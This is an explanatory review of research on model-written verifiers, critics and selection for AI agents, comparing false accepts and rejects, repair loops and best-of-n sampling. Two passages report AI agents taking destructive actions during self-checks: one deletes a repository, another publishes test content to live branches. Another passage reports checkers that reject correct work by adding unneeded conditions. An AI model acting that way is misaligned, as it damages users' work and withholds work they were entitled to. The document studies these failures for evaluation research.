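Veritas was compared with seven ordinary harnesses, all running the model GLM-5.2. The measure was Cohen's kappa, an agreement score corrected for chance, and missing verdicts counted as errors.

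| Benchmark | OpenCode | Best ordinary harness | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, 58 tasks | 0.563 | 0.726 | 0.787 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 138 tasks | 0.678 | 0.693 | 0.720 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, 33 tasks | 0.336 | 0.387 | 0.465 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science, 39 tasks | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.548 |

Veritas came first on all four benchmarks, but its lead over the best alternative was small. On τ²-bench, two runs of ordinary Claude Code differed by 0.083, which is more than Veritas's lead. Veritas's gain over OpenCode on that benchmark is more convincing, although Zhang and colleagues used its tasks to develop Veritas. With GPT-5.6 Sol instead of GLM-5.2, Codex scored higher than Veritas on the three benchmarks where they could be compared.

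The principles seem to matter most. When Zhang and colleagues removed them and kept the other two additions, the τ²-bench score fell from 0.787 to 0.250, well below ordinary OpenCode's score. The model used the extra information to write more conditions, which rejected more correct work.

Even with the principles, false rejects remained the main problem on Terminal-Bench. Veritas's checkers accepted only 15 of the 33 reference solutions (45%). They returned no verdict on seven of the 189 outputs, so they must have rejected at least 11 of the other 18 reference solutions. They correctly rejected 97% of the outputs from a worker that did nothing and 89% of the damaged or incomplete outputs.

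#### Missing rules and guessed answers

A model that can't see the rules for a task may have to guess them when it writes a checker. In one airline task, a customer asked for a basic-economy booking with all the free baggage she was allowed. The airline's policy gave her one free bag because she was a silver member, but the model writing the checker couldn't see the policy. Ordinary Claude Code looked through the existing basic-economy bookings, found none with a bag, and concluded that the allowance was zero, so its checker rejected the correct booking.

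With Veritas's additions, the model found a rule from another task that gave silver members two free bags in economy. It reasoned that basic economy probably allowed one fewer, and its checker accepted the booking. The rule helped, but the model still had to guess and happened to be right.

In the other task, a worker uses 11 labelled examples to predict which positions in six protein sequences have an unnamed feature. Qwen3.7-Plus, running in the Qwen Code harness, fitted its own rule to the examples and wrote a checker that accepted only that rule's answers. The rule was wrong, so the checker rejected the reference solution.

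Under Veritas, the same model decided that it didn't need to solve the problem. Its checker required the right format and tested whether every predicted position contained cysteine, the amino acid at all the labelled positions. It gave the correct verdict on all seven test outputs, but the wrong ones all had missing or damaged answer files. An answer with the wrong cysteines would presumably have passed, so the perfect score is little evidence of how the checker would handle a plausible wrong answer.

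#### Do the original checks err in the opposite direction?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that generated checkers are mostly too strict and official ones mostly too lenient. They tested the official checks of 146 τ²-bench tasks on slightly wrong solutions and on solutions that differed from the reference only in harmless ways. The official checks never rejected a harmless variation, but on 33 tasks they accepted at least one slightly wrong solution. On another 24 tasks, a worker that did nothing passed the database comparison.

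This is better evidence of leniency than the earlier audits that started from failed attempts, because Zhang and colleagues looked for both kinds of error. Their harmless variations were simple, though, such as one extra read-only query. On Terminal-Bench, they also excluded 22 of the 66 tasks because the reference solution failed the official tests in their environment. They attributed these failures to the environment, but the exclusion would also have removed any tests that were too strict.

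The generated checkers are scored against the official verdicts, so they also look too strict when they correctly reject work that the official checks still pass. But this can't explain why Veritas's checkers rejected so many reference solutions.

*Veritas* and VerifierBench share three authors, so their similar conclusions aren't fully independent.

### Giving the model a reference solution

A model that could see a correct solution could at least confirm that its checker accepts it. In *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the model an implementation of the requested feature but didn't say whether it was correct. *SpecGuardBench* has no authors in common with *Veritas* or VerifierBench.

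They took 30 features from 13 open-source Python projects and used Claude Opus 5 to split the feature descriptions into separate requirements, 291 of which became tasks. For each one, a coding agent receives the requirement, the repository and the reference implementation. It writes checks for the requirement and a set of inputs on which to run them. Zhong and colleagues then run its work on three kinds of implementation:

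- the original implementation, which satisfies the requirement
- a version that breaks this requirement but still passes the project's existing tests
- at least one version that changes code unrelated to the requirement and should therefore pass

An agent succeeds on a task only if its checks reject the broken version and accept all the others. None of the four agents succeeded on more than 63% of the tasks. Each agent's success rate was 11 to 22 percentage points below the rate at which it detected the broken version, because its checks also rejected versions they should have accepted.

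The agents relied too much on the reference implementation, even though they had instructions to treat the written requirement as the standard. When Zhong and colleagues gave them a broken reference, each agent's success rate fell by another 19 to 31 points, because its checks accepted the broken version or rejected the correct one. In the budget program, a model given the text-date patch as its reference could write a checker that passes only when the bank's expense is missing.

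Poor inputs accounted for at most 33% to 42% of failures, depending on the agent. Even when Zhong and colleagues supplied inputs that exposed the fault, the checks written by three of the four agents still accepted most of the broken versions they had previously missed.

These tasks are deliberately difficult, since the project's own tests miss every broken version, and an agent might do better on ordinary mistakes. However, checks that pass here could still reject a valid implementation that nobody tried, so Zhong and colleagues treat the success rates as upper bounds. Two language models created and screened the implementations, although human reviewers confirmed 98% of those decisions in a sample of 50 tasks.

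### Tests that miss the same faults

Generated tests can also accept incorrect programs if they cover only the cases that their author thought of. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench, a benchmark whose tests come largely from model-written input generators. When they submitted these programs to LeetCode, a programming site with its own tests, 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard problems failed LeetCode's tests.

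Models including DeepSeek-V3 wrote 50 tests for each of 1,840 contest problems, each test with an input and an expected output. The tests were then run on incorrect human submissions, an average of about 37 per problem. The suites often caught fewer than 60% of the incorrect submissions, and caught every incorrect submission for fewer than 10% of the problems. The models' own solutions passed these tests easily. When a model makes the same oversight in a program and in its tests, the tests cannot reveal it.

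Ma and colleagues also found that language models' errors tend to be more alike than human errors. Tests that catch typical model errors may therefore miss faults that people introduce. The models they tested are now old, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current ones.

This result is consistent with the high rate of false rejects in VerifierBench. Ma and colleagues ran each generated test against a correct solution and discarded it if the expected output was wrong. Very few tests remained. The discarded tests would have rejected correct programs, so the published detection rates reflect only how lenient the remaining tests were. Yin and colleagues scored each checker as the model wrote it, including any wrong conditions.

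#### Why adding more tests stops helping

Writing more tests brings diminishing returns if they resemble one another. Let d be the average chance that one test exposes a particular fault, and ρ the average correlation between tests, where 0 means they succeed or fail independently. Ma and colleagues approximate the number of independent tests that n correlated tests are worth as

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

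The chance that at least one test exposes the fault is then roughly 1 − (1 − d)^m. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ, so the detection rate levels off below 100%. Suppose that each test has a 20% chance of exposing the fault and the correlation is 0.1:

| Number of tests | Detection rate if independent | Detection rate with correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 69% |
| 50 | More than 99.9% | 85% |
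| 100 | More than 99.9% | 87% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 89% |

The numbers in this example are made up, but the measured detection rates levelled off in the same way. In one comparison on problems from the contest site AtCoder, 100 tests with random inputs caught 83% of incorrect submissions, but they caught every incorrect submission for only 22% of the problems.

Ma and colleagues got better results with SAGA, a method that shows the model ten correct human solutions to each problem, along with failed submissions and the corrected programs that followed them. With only 50 tests, SAGA caught about 94% of the incorrect submissions overall, and for 41% of the problems it caught all of them. The method relies on past submissions, which number in the thousands on a contest site but usually don't exist for a new feature request.

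## What happens when a wrong verdict blocks, releases or sends back an answer?

The harm from a wrong verdict depends on what happens to the answer afterwards. Some systems use the verdict as a release gate, which delivers or withholds the answer without changing it. Others return the verdict to the worker as feedback, and the worker revises the answer.

Suppose a worker writes a correct patch for the budget program, one that handles the bank's dates, and the verifier wrongly rejects it. If the system only blocks rejected answers, the user doesn't get the patch, but a person who reviews rejections can recover it. If the system sends the patch back with feedback, the worker receives a complaint about working code and may break it while trying to fix it. The immediate result of a false accept is the same in both systems. The user gets a patch that loses expenses, and the worker isn't told that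 anything is wrong.

A verifier that only blocks or releases the worker's answers can only change which ones people receive, whereas one that sends answers back with feedback can raise or lower the number that are correct.

### A gate on customer-service work

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) tested a gate on the Retail part of τ²-bench, a simulated shop where workers cancel orders, exchange goods and issue refunds. With the gate in place, six models attempted 16 tasks up to three times each, which gave 229 episodes, each a complete conversation with a simulated customer. The benchmark's own check labelled 92 correct and 137 wrong.

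The verifier was the same model as the worker. It received at most the last eight messages between worker and customer, each cut to 300 characters, and had no access to the shop's database. An episode counted as rejected if the verifier's reply contained the word "INCOMPLETE".

| | Correct episodes | Wrong episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 16 (17%) | 83 (61%) |
| Accepted | 76 | 48 |
| Ended without a claim to be finished | 0 | 6 |

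Without the rejections, 57.21% of these 229 episodes would have been false accepts ("false passes" in the study). With the rejections, 20.96% were. Both percentages describe the same episodes, so only the verdicts can explain the difference. A separate set of runs with no verifier had a similar false-pass rate, 58.30%.

That is a large improvement for a verifier with so little evidence, but the 21% is a share of all episodes, including those the gate blocked. Among accepted episodes, the share that were correct rose from 41% to only 61%, so about two in five were still wrong.

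The gate also helped much less when the worker was stronger. The published rates for each model imply that the two DeepSeek models, which were right in 62% of their episodes, rejected only 8 of their 34 wrong ones. The other four models were right in 26% of their episodes and rejected 75 of 103 wrong ones. Each model judged its own work, so the DeepSeek models may have made subtler mistakes, judged more leniently, or both. The pooled 61% rejection rate mostly reflects the four weaker models.

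Some of the 16 false rejects may have been justified. The *Veritas* experiments found that τ²-bench's official checks sometimes accept slightly wrong solutions, and any such episode would count here as correct. However, the false-reject rate was higher in a small pilot in the benchmark's Airline environment, where the verifier rejected 7 of 17 correct episodes (41%) along with 25 of 41 wrong ones (again 61%).

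In these experiments, rejecting the work doesn't undo it. The worker has already changed the shop's records by the time the verifier reads the conversation, so a refund on the wrong order stays in place. A patch is easier to hold back, because the user's program doesn't change until someone merges it. If the verifier wrongly rejects a correct refund and the system lists the task as incomplete, a second attempt could pay the customer twice.

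### What is the gate worth?

Zhang and colleagues put a price on these outcomes by comparing each set-up with the same worker and no added help:

net value = V × ΔP + L × ΔF − ΔC

Here ΔP is the increase in the share of episodes that end correctly, and V is the value of one correct episode. ΔF is the fall in the share of false passes, and L is the loss from each false pass. ΔC is the added cost of running the models.

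For tasks that change the shop's records, the verifier's ΔF was 0.484 and its ΔC was $0.0079 per episode. That ΔF is larger than the 36-point fall above because the calculation pairs episodes and weights the six models equally. One of the models, Claude Haiku, had only ten pairs, and in all ten only the run without the gate was a false pass. But in four of those pairs the run with the gate was correct anyway, so the verdict can't be why it avoided a false pass.

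The data also show a ΔP of 0.066, but the verifier can't have caused it, since it runs after the benchmark has scored the episode. Zhang and colleagues therefore recalculated the gate's value with ΔP set to zero. They compared it with another kind of help, a plan someone had written in advance for each task.

| Loss from a false pass (L) | Value of the gate per episode | Value of the plans per episode |
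|---|---|---|
| $2 | $0.96 | $1.97 |
| $200 | $96.75 | $35.13 |

The plans mainly help the worker succeed, so they are more useful than the gate when mistakes do little harm, and less useful when mistakes do serious harm. Combining the same verifier with plans, repair and memory avoided hardly any more false passes than using the verifier alone, and added about 12 times as much cost.

The equation has no term for correct work that the gate withholds. ΔP counts a correct episode as a success even if the verifier rejects it, so a gate that blocked every answer would score very well when L is high. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a real deployment would have to account for this loss.

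Let L be the loss from a false pass and W the loss from withholding a correct answer. Ignoring the verifier's cost of under a cent, the Retail gate reduces the total loss if 83L is greater than 16W, so W can be up to about five times L. This limit depends on how often the worker is right. If a worker is right 95% of the time and the rejection rates stay the same, then out of 1,000 answers the gate stops 30 wrong ones and withholds 165 correct ones. The gate then reduces the total loss only if L is more than about five and a half times W.

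### When the worker gets another try

The Retail gate had no repair step. Suppose it did, and the worker revised every answer that the verifier rejected. Let f be the share of rejected wrong answers that revision fixes, and d the share of rejected correct answers that it damages. With p, a and b as in the first section, the worker's accuracy after one round is

p + (1 − p)(1 − b)f − p(1 − a)d

The Retail verifier rejected 61% of wrong answers (1 − b) and 17% of correct ones (1 − a). The two revision rates used below are invented. We assume that revision fixes 25% of the wrong answers it receives and damages 20% of the correct ones.

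| Per 1,000 answers | Worker right 40% of the time | Worker right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers sent back | 364 | 30 |
| Of these, fixed | 91 | 8 |
| Correct answers sent back | 70 | 165 |
| Of these, damaged | 14 | 33 |
| Correct answers after revision | 477 | 925 |

The weaker worker's accuracy rises from 40% to about 48%, while the stronger worker's falls from 95% to about 92.5%. The verifier and the revision process are equally good in both cases, but the stronger worker has few wrong answers to fix and many correct ones that revision could spoil.

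Gains and losses cancel out when

p = (1 − b)f / ((1 − b)f + (1 − a)d)

which is about 81% here. Above that accuracy, this feedback does more harm than good. A verifier that never rejected correct work would have no such limit. For an imperfect one, the limit depends heavily on f, which researchers can measure by rejecting only work that is actually wrong.

### How often does a rejection lead to a repair?

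*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) came close to this by using hidden tests as the source of the feedback. It built 280 chains of 20 coding requests each from the histories of 140 Python projects. A worker handles each request in a fresh conversation, starting from the code left by the earlier requests. Hidden tests check the result after every request. In the basic version, the worker never learns the outcome, and the chain continues whether or not the tests pass.

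In another version, a worker that failed the hidden tests received only a message that verification had failed and got one chance to repair its work. Workers fixed between a tenth and a third of their failures this way, depending on the model. When the message named the failing test, they fixed between a quarter and a half.

So the 25% in the invented example is realistic for a rejection without an explanation. If the Retail verifier's rejection rates and the 20% damage rate stay the same, fixing a tenth of the wrong answers would put the break-even accuracy at about 64%, and fixing half would raise it to about 90%. Strong workers therefore need specific feedback on their errors more than weak workers do.

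Cuadron and Gupta then gave the bare message after every failed request in a chain. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes all of the chain's hidden tests. The average completion rate for ten models rose from 51% to 59%, and individual models gained 1 to 22 percentage points. But the share of chains in which a previously passing test later failed also rose, by 3 to 9 points. Some repairs evidently damaged other parts of the program, even though the rejections that prompted them were correct.

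These gains are probably larger than a model verifier could achieve in the same position, because the hidden tests almost never reject correct work. Cuadron and Gupta had three models check each request's description against its tests, and revised the description until all three approved. They also confirmed that the original developers' code passes the tests. A model verifier would reject some correct code, and the worker would then revise it.

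The workers may not have been able to supply the message themselves. Cuadron and Gupta asked models to judge finished implementations without knowing who had written them, and the models' verdicts were right 53% of the time, far below the 90.8% that GPT-5.5 reached on hard contest programs. The mistakes may have been harder to find, because workers in the chains usually submitted code that had passed their own tests, so the remaining faults were ones that a model had already missed. Code spread across a whole project is also harder to judge than a single contest program.

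### The cost of a false accept that nobody notices

The chains also show what happens after a false accept. On average, the ten models completed 95% of the requests given one at a time, compared with 51% of the chains. This gap overstates the damage, because a chain has 20 requests and each one can fail. A worker with an independent 95% chance of completing each request would complete all 20 without a failure only 36% of the time. In the measured results, 39% of chains had no failures along the way.

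Better evidence comes from giving a worker the same request on different versions of the code. When all the earlier requests had passed their tests, workers did nearly as well on their own code as on the human developers' code, with a gap of at most 4 points for any model. When the project contained an undetected failure, they failed the next request about twice as often as on a clean project, and their success rate was 9 to 19 points lower than on the developers' code.

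The effects of undetected failures also seem to accumulate. Claude Opus 5 completed 95.8% of requests with no earlier failures, 92.2% after one, 86.0% after two and 61.1% after three or more. Some of that decline probably reflects project difficulty, since a project where a worker has already failed three times is likely to be hard.

Without feedback, workers rarely found old mistakes and eventually fixed only 14% to 33% of test failures. Mistakes that were repaired no longer made later requests harder.

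In the budget program, accepting the text-date patch could do more harm than leaving one spreadsheet incomplete. If the user next asks for monthly totals, a worker may build them on the faulty filter. L in the value equation would therefore have to be much larger for that false accept than for one on a request that nothing else depends on.

### Self-checking and independent critics

Hidden tests aren't available for new requests, so the feedback has to come from the worker or from another model. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 designs for organising this feedback. Seven coding models attempted 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench and about 30 from SWE-bench Verified, with three runs per task for each design.

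Thirteen of the designs leave the checking to the worker. It may receive instructions at the start to verify its work, reminders while it works, or a message when it tries to finish. The other four use an independent critic, a cheaper model (Qwen3.7-Plus) that starts with a fresh context. The critic can run its own checks in the worker's environment but may not change the work. It sends its findings to the worker, which then revises.

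The table gives the range of average results for each group of designs. Costs are relative to the same worker without the added check and include any revision.

| Type of check | Terminal-Bench gain, points | SWE-bench gain, points | Terminal-Bench cost | SWE-bench cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start (2 designs) | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 1.03 to 1.08 times | 0.93 to 0.94 times |
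| Reminders during the work (3 designs) | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.90 to 1.12 times | 0.85 to 0.89 times |
| Self-check at the end (8 designs) | 0.7 to 6.0 | −0.5 to 6.2 | 1.60 to 1.76 times for designs that reject the work | 1.48 to 1.56 times for designs that reject the work |
| Independent critic (4 designs) | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.13 to 1.25 times | 1.00 to 1.04 times |

The critic looks like the better choice, mainly because it costs less. On SWE-bench Verified, the best critic design gained 6.6 points and the best self-check gained 6.2, a difference that could easily be chance. Scores for individual models are especially noisy. They move in steps of about 1.1 points on that benchmark, which suggests that each depends on only about 87 runs.

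The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the critic's independence. The critic has a fresh context, is always a different model from the worker, and reports specific faults. Any of these could explain its advantage.

Zhang and colleagues also had people compare the results of 18 visual tasks, such as building a playable game or a 3D product page, without knowing which design had produced them. These raters preferred the critic designs to the unchecked worker by 13 to 24 percentage points. The margins for the three self-checking designs tested here ranged from −3 to +3 points. Much of the critic's lead comes from one model, Qwen3.8-Max, for which the margins were 71 to 92 points. For the other six models, they were between −7 and +27 points.

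#### Rejecting work without judging it

Three of the self-checking designs block the worker's attempt to finish and prompt it to continue. Because no separate model has judged the work, they block correct answers as well as wrong ones. This makes them a useful test of how workers respond to feedback that may be false.

In one of these designs, workers changed files in 86% to 96% of the Terminal-Bench runs where such a rejection occurred. Average accuracy on that benchmark still rose in all three designs, by 2.1 to 6.0 points from a baseline of 55.1%, so revision must have fixed more answers than it damaged. The design with the 6-point gain fixed about 13% of the wrong answers if it damaged no correct ones, and nearly 20% if it damaged 5% of the correct ones.

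Many workers in these trials made plenty of mistakes, so revision had more room to help. The result doesn't show that blanket rejection would help a worker already right 95% of the time. Even in these trials, blanket rejection sometimes lowered scores. Kimi K2.7 Code, for example, lost 4.8 points on Terminal-Bench under one version.

#### Useful findings and spoiled results

The critic worked well on a Terminal-Bench task called cobol-modernization, where it found a bug that the worker's tests had missed. The worker had translated a COBOL program into Python and tested it on valid and invalid transactions. The critic tried a subtraction with a result below zero. The Python program wrote a minus sign, but the COBOL field has no room for one, so the records no longer matched the required format. The worker reproduced the bug, fixed it and passed.

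But a correct finding doesn't help if the worker can't act on it in time. On another task, the critic confirmed that a program failed to clean up properly after someone cancelled its jobs. The run reached its 45-minute limit before the worker finished a repair.

Checking can also damage the work. In a task called git-multibranch, the worker sets up a code repository that publishes each branch as a website. Two attempts went wrong during verification:

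- Qwen3.7-Max, which had instructions to verify its work, deleted the repository to prepare another test. This removed the script that publishes the sites. It rebuilt the repository, but the result failed the benchmark's final test.
- Kimi K2.7 Code received a message to recheck its work before finishing. It published test content to the live branches, left it there and failed.

The same models passed this task in separate runs without the added checks. The damaging test therefore seems to have caused both failures, although this doesn't prove that either worker had a correct result before starting it. Letting the worker test a disposable copy would prevent this damage. The damage can occur even when the verdict is correct, because a verifier that changes the work can break it and then accurately report that it is broken.

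### A gain doesn't reveal the critic's error rate

The best critic's 9.5-point gain doesn't show that its verdicts are accurate. In the revision formula, the net gain depends on the critic's two error rates and on how often the worker fixes wrong answers and damages correct ones. The rates below are invented. All three rows start from the Terminal-Bench baseline of 55.1% and assume that the worker fixes 35% of the wrong answers it gets back.

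| Wrong answers sent back | Correct answers sent back | Correct answers damaged, of those sent back | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | Not applicable | 9.4 points |
| 90% | 42% | 20% | 9.5 points |
| 100% | 100% | 11% | 9.7 points |

The critic in the first row never flags correct work and the one in the last row flags everything, yet their effects on average accuracy are almost the same. If they were used as gates, the first would let every correct answer through and the last would block every answer.

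To measure the critic's own errors, researchers would have to grade each answer before the critic sees it, record the verdict, and grade the answer again after revision. Comparing average accuracy with and without the critic shows whether adding this critic to this worker is worth the money, but it can't replace those three records.

### More rounds of feedback

If one round of feedback helps, a team may want to repeat it. In the 17-design comparison, Zhang and colleagues tested this on Terminal-Bench.

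| Feedback | Accuracy | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| One critic, two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| One critic, four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |

Most of the improvement came from the second round, but its effect varied by worker. It raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi K2.7 Code from 60.7% to 58.3%. Four critics in one round did about as well as four rounds and cost less, because the worker revised only once, after receiving all the findings together.

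If a loop continues until the verifier accepts something, each round gives the worker another chance to succeed, but also gives the verifier another chance to accept a wrong answer. *CP-AGENT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a race between two events, either of which ends the loop. In any round that the loop reaches, h is the chance that the check accepts a correct program, and q is the chance that it accepts a wrong one.

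Suppose h is 30% and q is 10% in every round.

| Rounds allowed | Ends with a correct program | Ends with a wrong program | No program accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| 5 | 69% | 23% | 8% |
| No limit | 75% | 25% | 0% |

Extra rounds leave fewer requests unanswered, but the ratio of correct to wrong deliveries stays at three to one. Lowering q improves that ratio. With q at 5%, five rounds would deliver a correct program 76% of the time and a wrong one 13% of the time.

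In practice, h and q are unknown and may change from round to round. Wang and colleagues estimate them from earlier problems where they know the true outcome, then use cautious limits, with a low value for h and a high one for q. For T rounds, they show that the chance of delivering a correct program before a wrong one is at least

(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q_T) − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_T)

With the constant rates above and five rounds, this guarantees 42%, well below the true 69%. The guarantee also assumes that new problems come from the same distribution as the earlier ones, so a team that changes the kind of request it sends would need new estimates.

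CP-AGENT checks programs in two stages to lower q. If 40% of candidates are wrong but pass the first stage, and the second stage passes a quarter of those, then q is at most 0.4 × 0.25, or 10%. The second stage's pass rate has to be measured on wrong programs that passed the first stage. A rate measured on all wrong programs could be much too low, because those that pass the first stage may be the hardest to catch.

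False rejects affect this calculation only by lowering h, because the loop continues after a rejection. That is reasonable if the worker keeps the rejected program and can return to it. If the worker overwrites a correct program with a worse one, h may fall in every later round. Saving each version before revision would keep the correct program available, but the system would still need a basis for choosing it over the newer one.

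Wang and colleagues report that CP-AGENT raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of hard contest problems, from 25.8% to 48.5%. The system also retrieves lessons from earlier problems, so better checking accounts for only part of that gain.

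## What happens when a verifier picks among attempts or supplies training rewards?

A worker can attempt the same request many times and let the verifier choose which attempt the user receives. A developer can also collect thousands of attempts and train a model on the ones the verifier accepts. Both uses apply the verifier's error rates repeatedly, so the result can be much worse than one would expect from a single verdict.

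### Drawing attempts until one passes

The simplest method is to deliver the first attempt that the verifier accepts. Suppose attempts at a problem are independent and the rates p, a and b stay fixed. Each attempt is correct and accepted with probability pa, wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)b, and rejected with probability r = 1 − pa − (1 − p)b.

The system reaches attempt k only if the verifier has rejected the previous k − 1, which has probability r^(k−1). Over K attempts, the chances of the two kinds of delivery are

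correct: pa × (1 + r + r² + … + r^(K−1))

wrong: (1 − p)b × (1 + r + r² + … + r^(K−1))

The long factor is the same in both, so it cancels out of the ratio. The share of delivered answers that are correct is therefore pa / (pa + (1 − p)b), the same as the verifier's precision on a single attempt. Extra attempts can't raise this share, so the ratio in the earlier CP-AGENT example stayed at three to one.

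*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) concludes from this limit that a weak model can't catch up with a strong one, however many attempts it makes, if the strong model's first attempt is correct more often than the weak model's accepted attempts are.

False rejects do little harm if the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, as with a mathematical proof checker, because the worker can try again. If the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, false rejects also lower precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. For example, if 60% of attempts are correct and the verifier accepts 10% of wrong ones, precision falls from 93% to 87% when the share of correct attempts it accepts is halved from 90% to 45%.

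### Why the limit differs from problem to problem

If the worker solves one problem in 60% of attempts and another in 2%, and the verifier has a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 on both, precision is 93% for the first problem and 16% for the second. If the system retries each problem until the verifier accepts an answer, an average of 54% of the accepted answers will be correct. Pooling the attempts first would give a misleading 80%, because the calculation would use the average solve rate of 31% for both problems.

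The 80% precision is correct if the worker gets only one attempt at each problem. The verifier rejects most attempts at the hard problem, so few of them reach the user. If the worker retries after a rejection, more answers to the hard problem reach the user, and most of those are wrong. The table shows 1,000 requests, split evenly between the two kinds of problem.

| Attempts allowed | Correct answers delivered | Wrong answers delivered | No answer | Precision |
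|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 279 | 69 | 652 | 80% |
| 4 | 481 | 198 | 321 | 71% |
| 10 | 520 | 334 | 146 | 61% |
| No limit | 543 | 457 | 0 | 54% |

Going from four attempts to ten adds 39 correct answers and 136 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit here is three attempts.

Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in models from 2024 and earlier. They used the ordinary tests of HumanEval and MBPP as the verifier, then used much larger test suites to check which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often, and many of these models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. One wrongly accepted function was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list. It also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the ordinary tests contained only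 whole numbers.

When the HumanEval tasks were split by difficulty, Llama 3.1 8B solved the easier 58% in 87% of attempts and the harder 42% in 13%. The ordinary tests accepted every correct program and about a quarter of the wrong ones. Those rates imply that 84% of accepted programs would be correct if the model had one attempt per task, and 72% if it could keep trying until a program passed.

Stroebl and colleagues also sampled 200 programs per task and assigned a penalty to false accepts. When the penalty was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted. At higher penalties, the best limit could be zero, meaning it was better not to use the model. For Code Llama, precision fell more slowly, and the best limit was much higher when the penalty was low. They couldn't explain the difference.

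These tasks are short functions and the models are several generations old, so the measured rates are out of date, but the algebra doesn't depend on them.

### When the limit doesn't apply

The limit assumes that error rates are fixed and that the worker doesn't learn from earlier attempts. Useful feedback may raise p from one attempt to the next, and a verifier that gathers new evidence may lower b.

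The limit also assumes that the verifier only accepts or rejects. In that case, collecting 30 attempts and picking at random among the accepted ones doesn't raise precision, since each accepted attempt is still correct with the same probability. A verifier that scores the attempts and picks the highest can do better. Taking the top score out of 30 works like a very strict threshold, which gets stricter as the pool grows. If wrong attempts almost never get the very highest scores, precision rises with pool size.

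A larger pool of attempts can lead a verifier to choose worse patches, because a single wrong patch with an unusually high score can beat all the correct ones. *SWE-RM* compared verifiers that read patches without running them and were trained on different amounts of data. As the pool grew, those trained on more than 20,000 examples generally chose better patches, but some trained on fewer than 5,000 chose worse ones.

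### How much does selection gain?

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared selection by tests with selection by reading, using the same 26 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task. The table also includes two later verifiers on that benchmark. Perfect selection counts a task as solved if any attempt in the pool passes the benchmark's tests.

| Verifier | Worker | Attempts per task | One attempt | Verifier's choice | Perfect selection |
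|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, tests | R2E-Gym-32B | 26 | 34.4% | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| Jain and colleagues, reading only | R2E-Gym-32B | 26 | 34.4% | 42.8% | 64.4% |
| Jain and colleagues, combined | R2E-Gym-32B | 26 | 34.4% | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 16 | 22.6% | 40.6% | 51.4% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 16 | 39.6% | 54.2% | 65.6% |
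| *SWE-RM* | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 32 | 51.6% | 62.0% | – |
| *SWE-RM* | Qwen3-Coder-Max | 32 | 67.0% | 74.6% | – |

Tests alone and reading alone each captured about 30% of the available gain. The combined verifier captured 55%, and the criteria that Raghavendra and colleagues used captured 56% to 63%. The verifiers can't be ranked by these shares, because the workers, the pools and the strength of the verifying models differ.

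#### Tests and reading make different mistakes

The test-based verifier in *R2E-Gym* keeps the patches that do best on the project's existing tests, then ranks them by how many newly generated tests they pass. A trained testing agent writes the new tests after exploring the project. For most tasks, fewer than 20% of the new tests gave different results for the best-ranked correct and incorrect patches, so ties were common. In a small share of tasks, up to 10% of the new tests passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones.

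The reading-only verifier is a 14-billion-parameter model that reads the patch and the worker's record, then predicts YES or NO. Its score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO, so ties are rare. The worker's remarks can mislead it, as when it accepted a wrong SymPy patch after the worker had written that the fix worked and covered the edge cases. The record still helped on average. The verifier trained with it chose a correct patch for 42.8% of tasks, compared with 37.6% for one trained on patches alone.

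The combined verifier discards patches with low reading scores, ranks the rest by tests passed and uses the reading score to break ties. It solved 51.0% of tasks, compared with 49.8% without the initial discarding and 47.4% with only the existing tests. Improving the tests was also more efficient than generating more patches. Going from 16 to 21 attempts per task raised the result from 47.6% to 48.4%, while adding five runs of the testing agent instead raised it to 49.3%.

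#### How much of the gain needs a verifier?

Raghavendra and colleagues compared their written criteria with several other ways of choosing from the same pools. One method picks the patch whose text is most similar to the other 15, without judging whether it is correct.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Most similar to the others | 33.2% | 47.6% |
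| Model-written tests | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch by a stronger model | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Model reads and scores the patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Written criteria | 40.6% | 54.2% |

Similarity alone produced more than half as much gain as the criteria, so a verifier's improvement over one attempt is larger than what its judgement adds. The criteria beat direct scoring by about 4 points, but the standard error on the 54.2% result is about 2.2, so that lead is plausible but uncertain. Criteria written without access to the repository scored 4.0 points lower for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 points lower for Qwen3-Coder.

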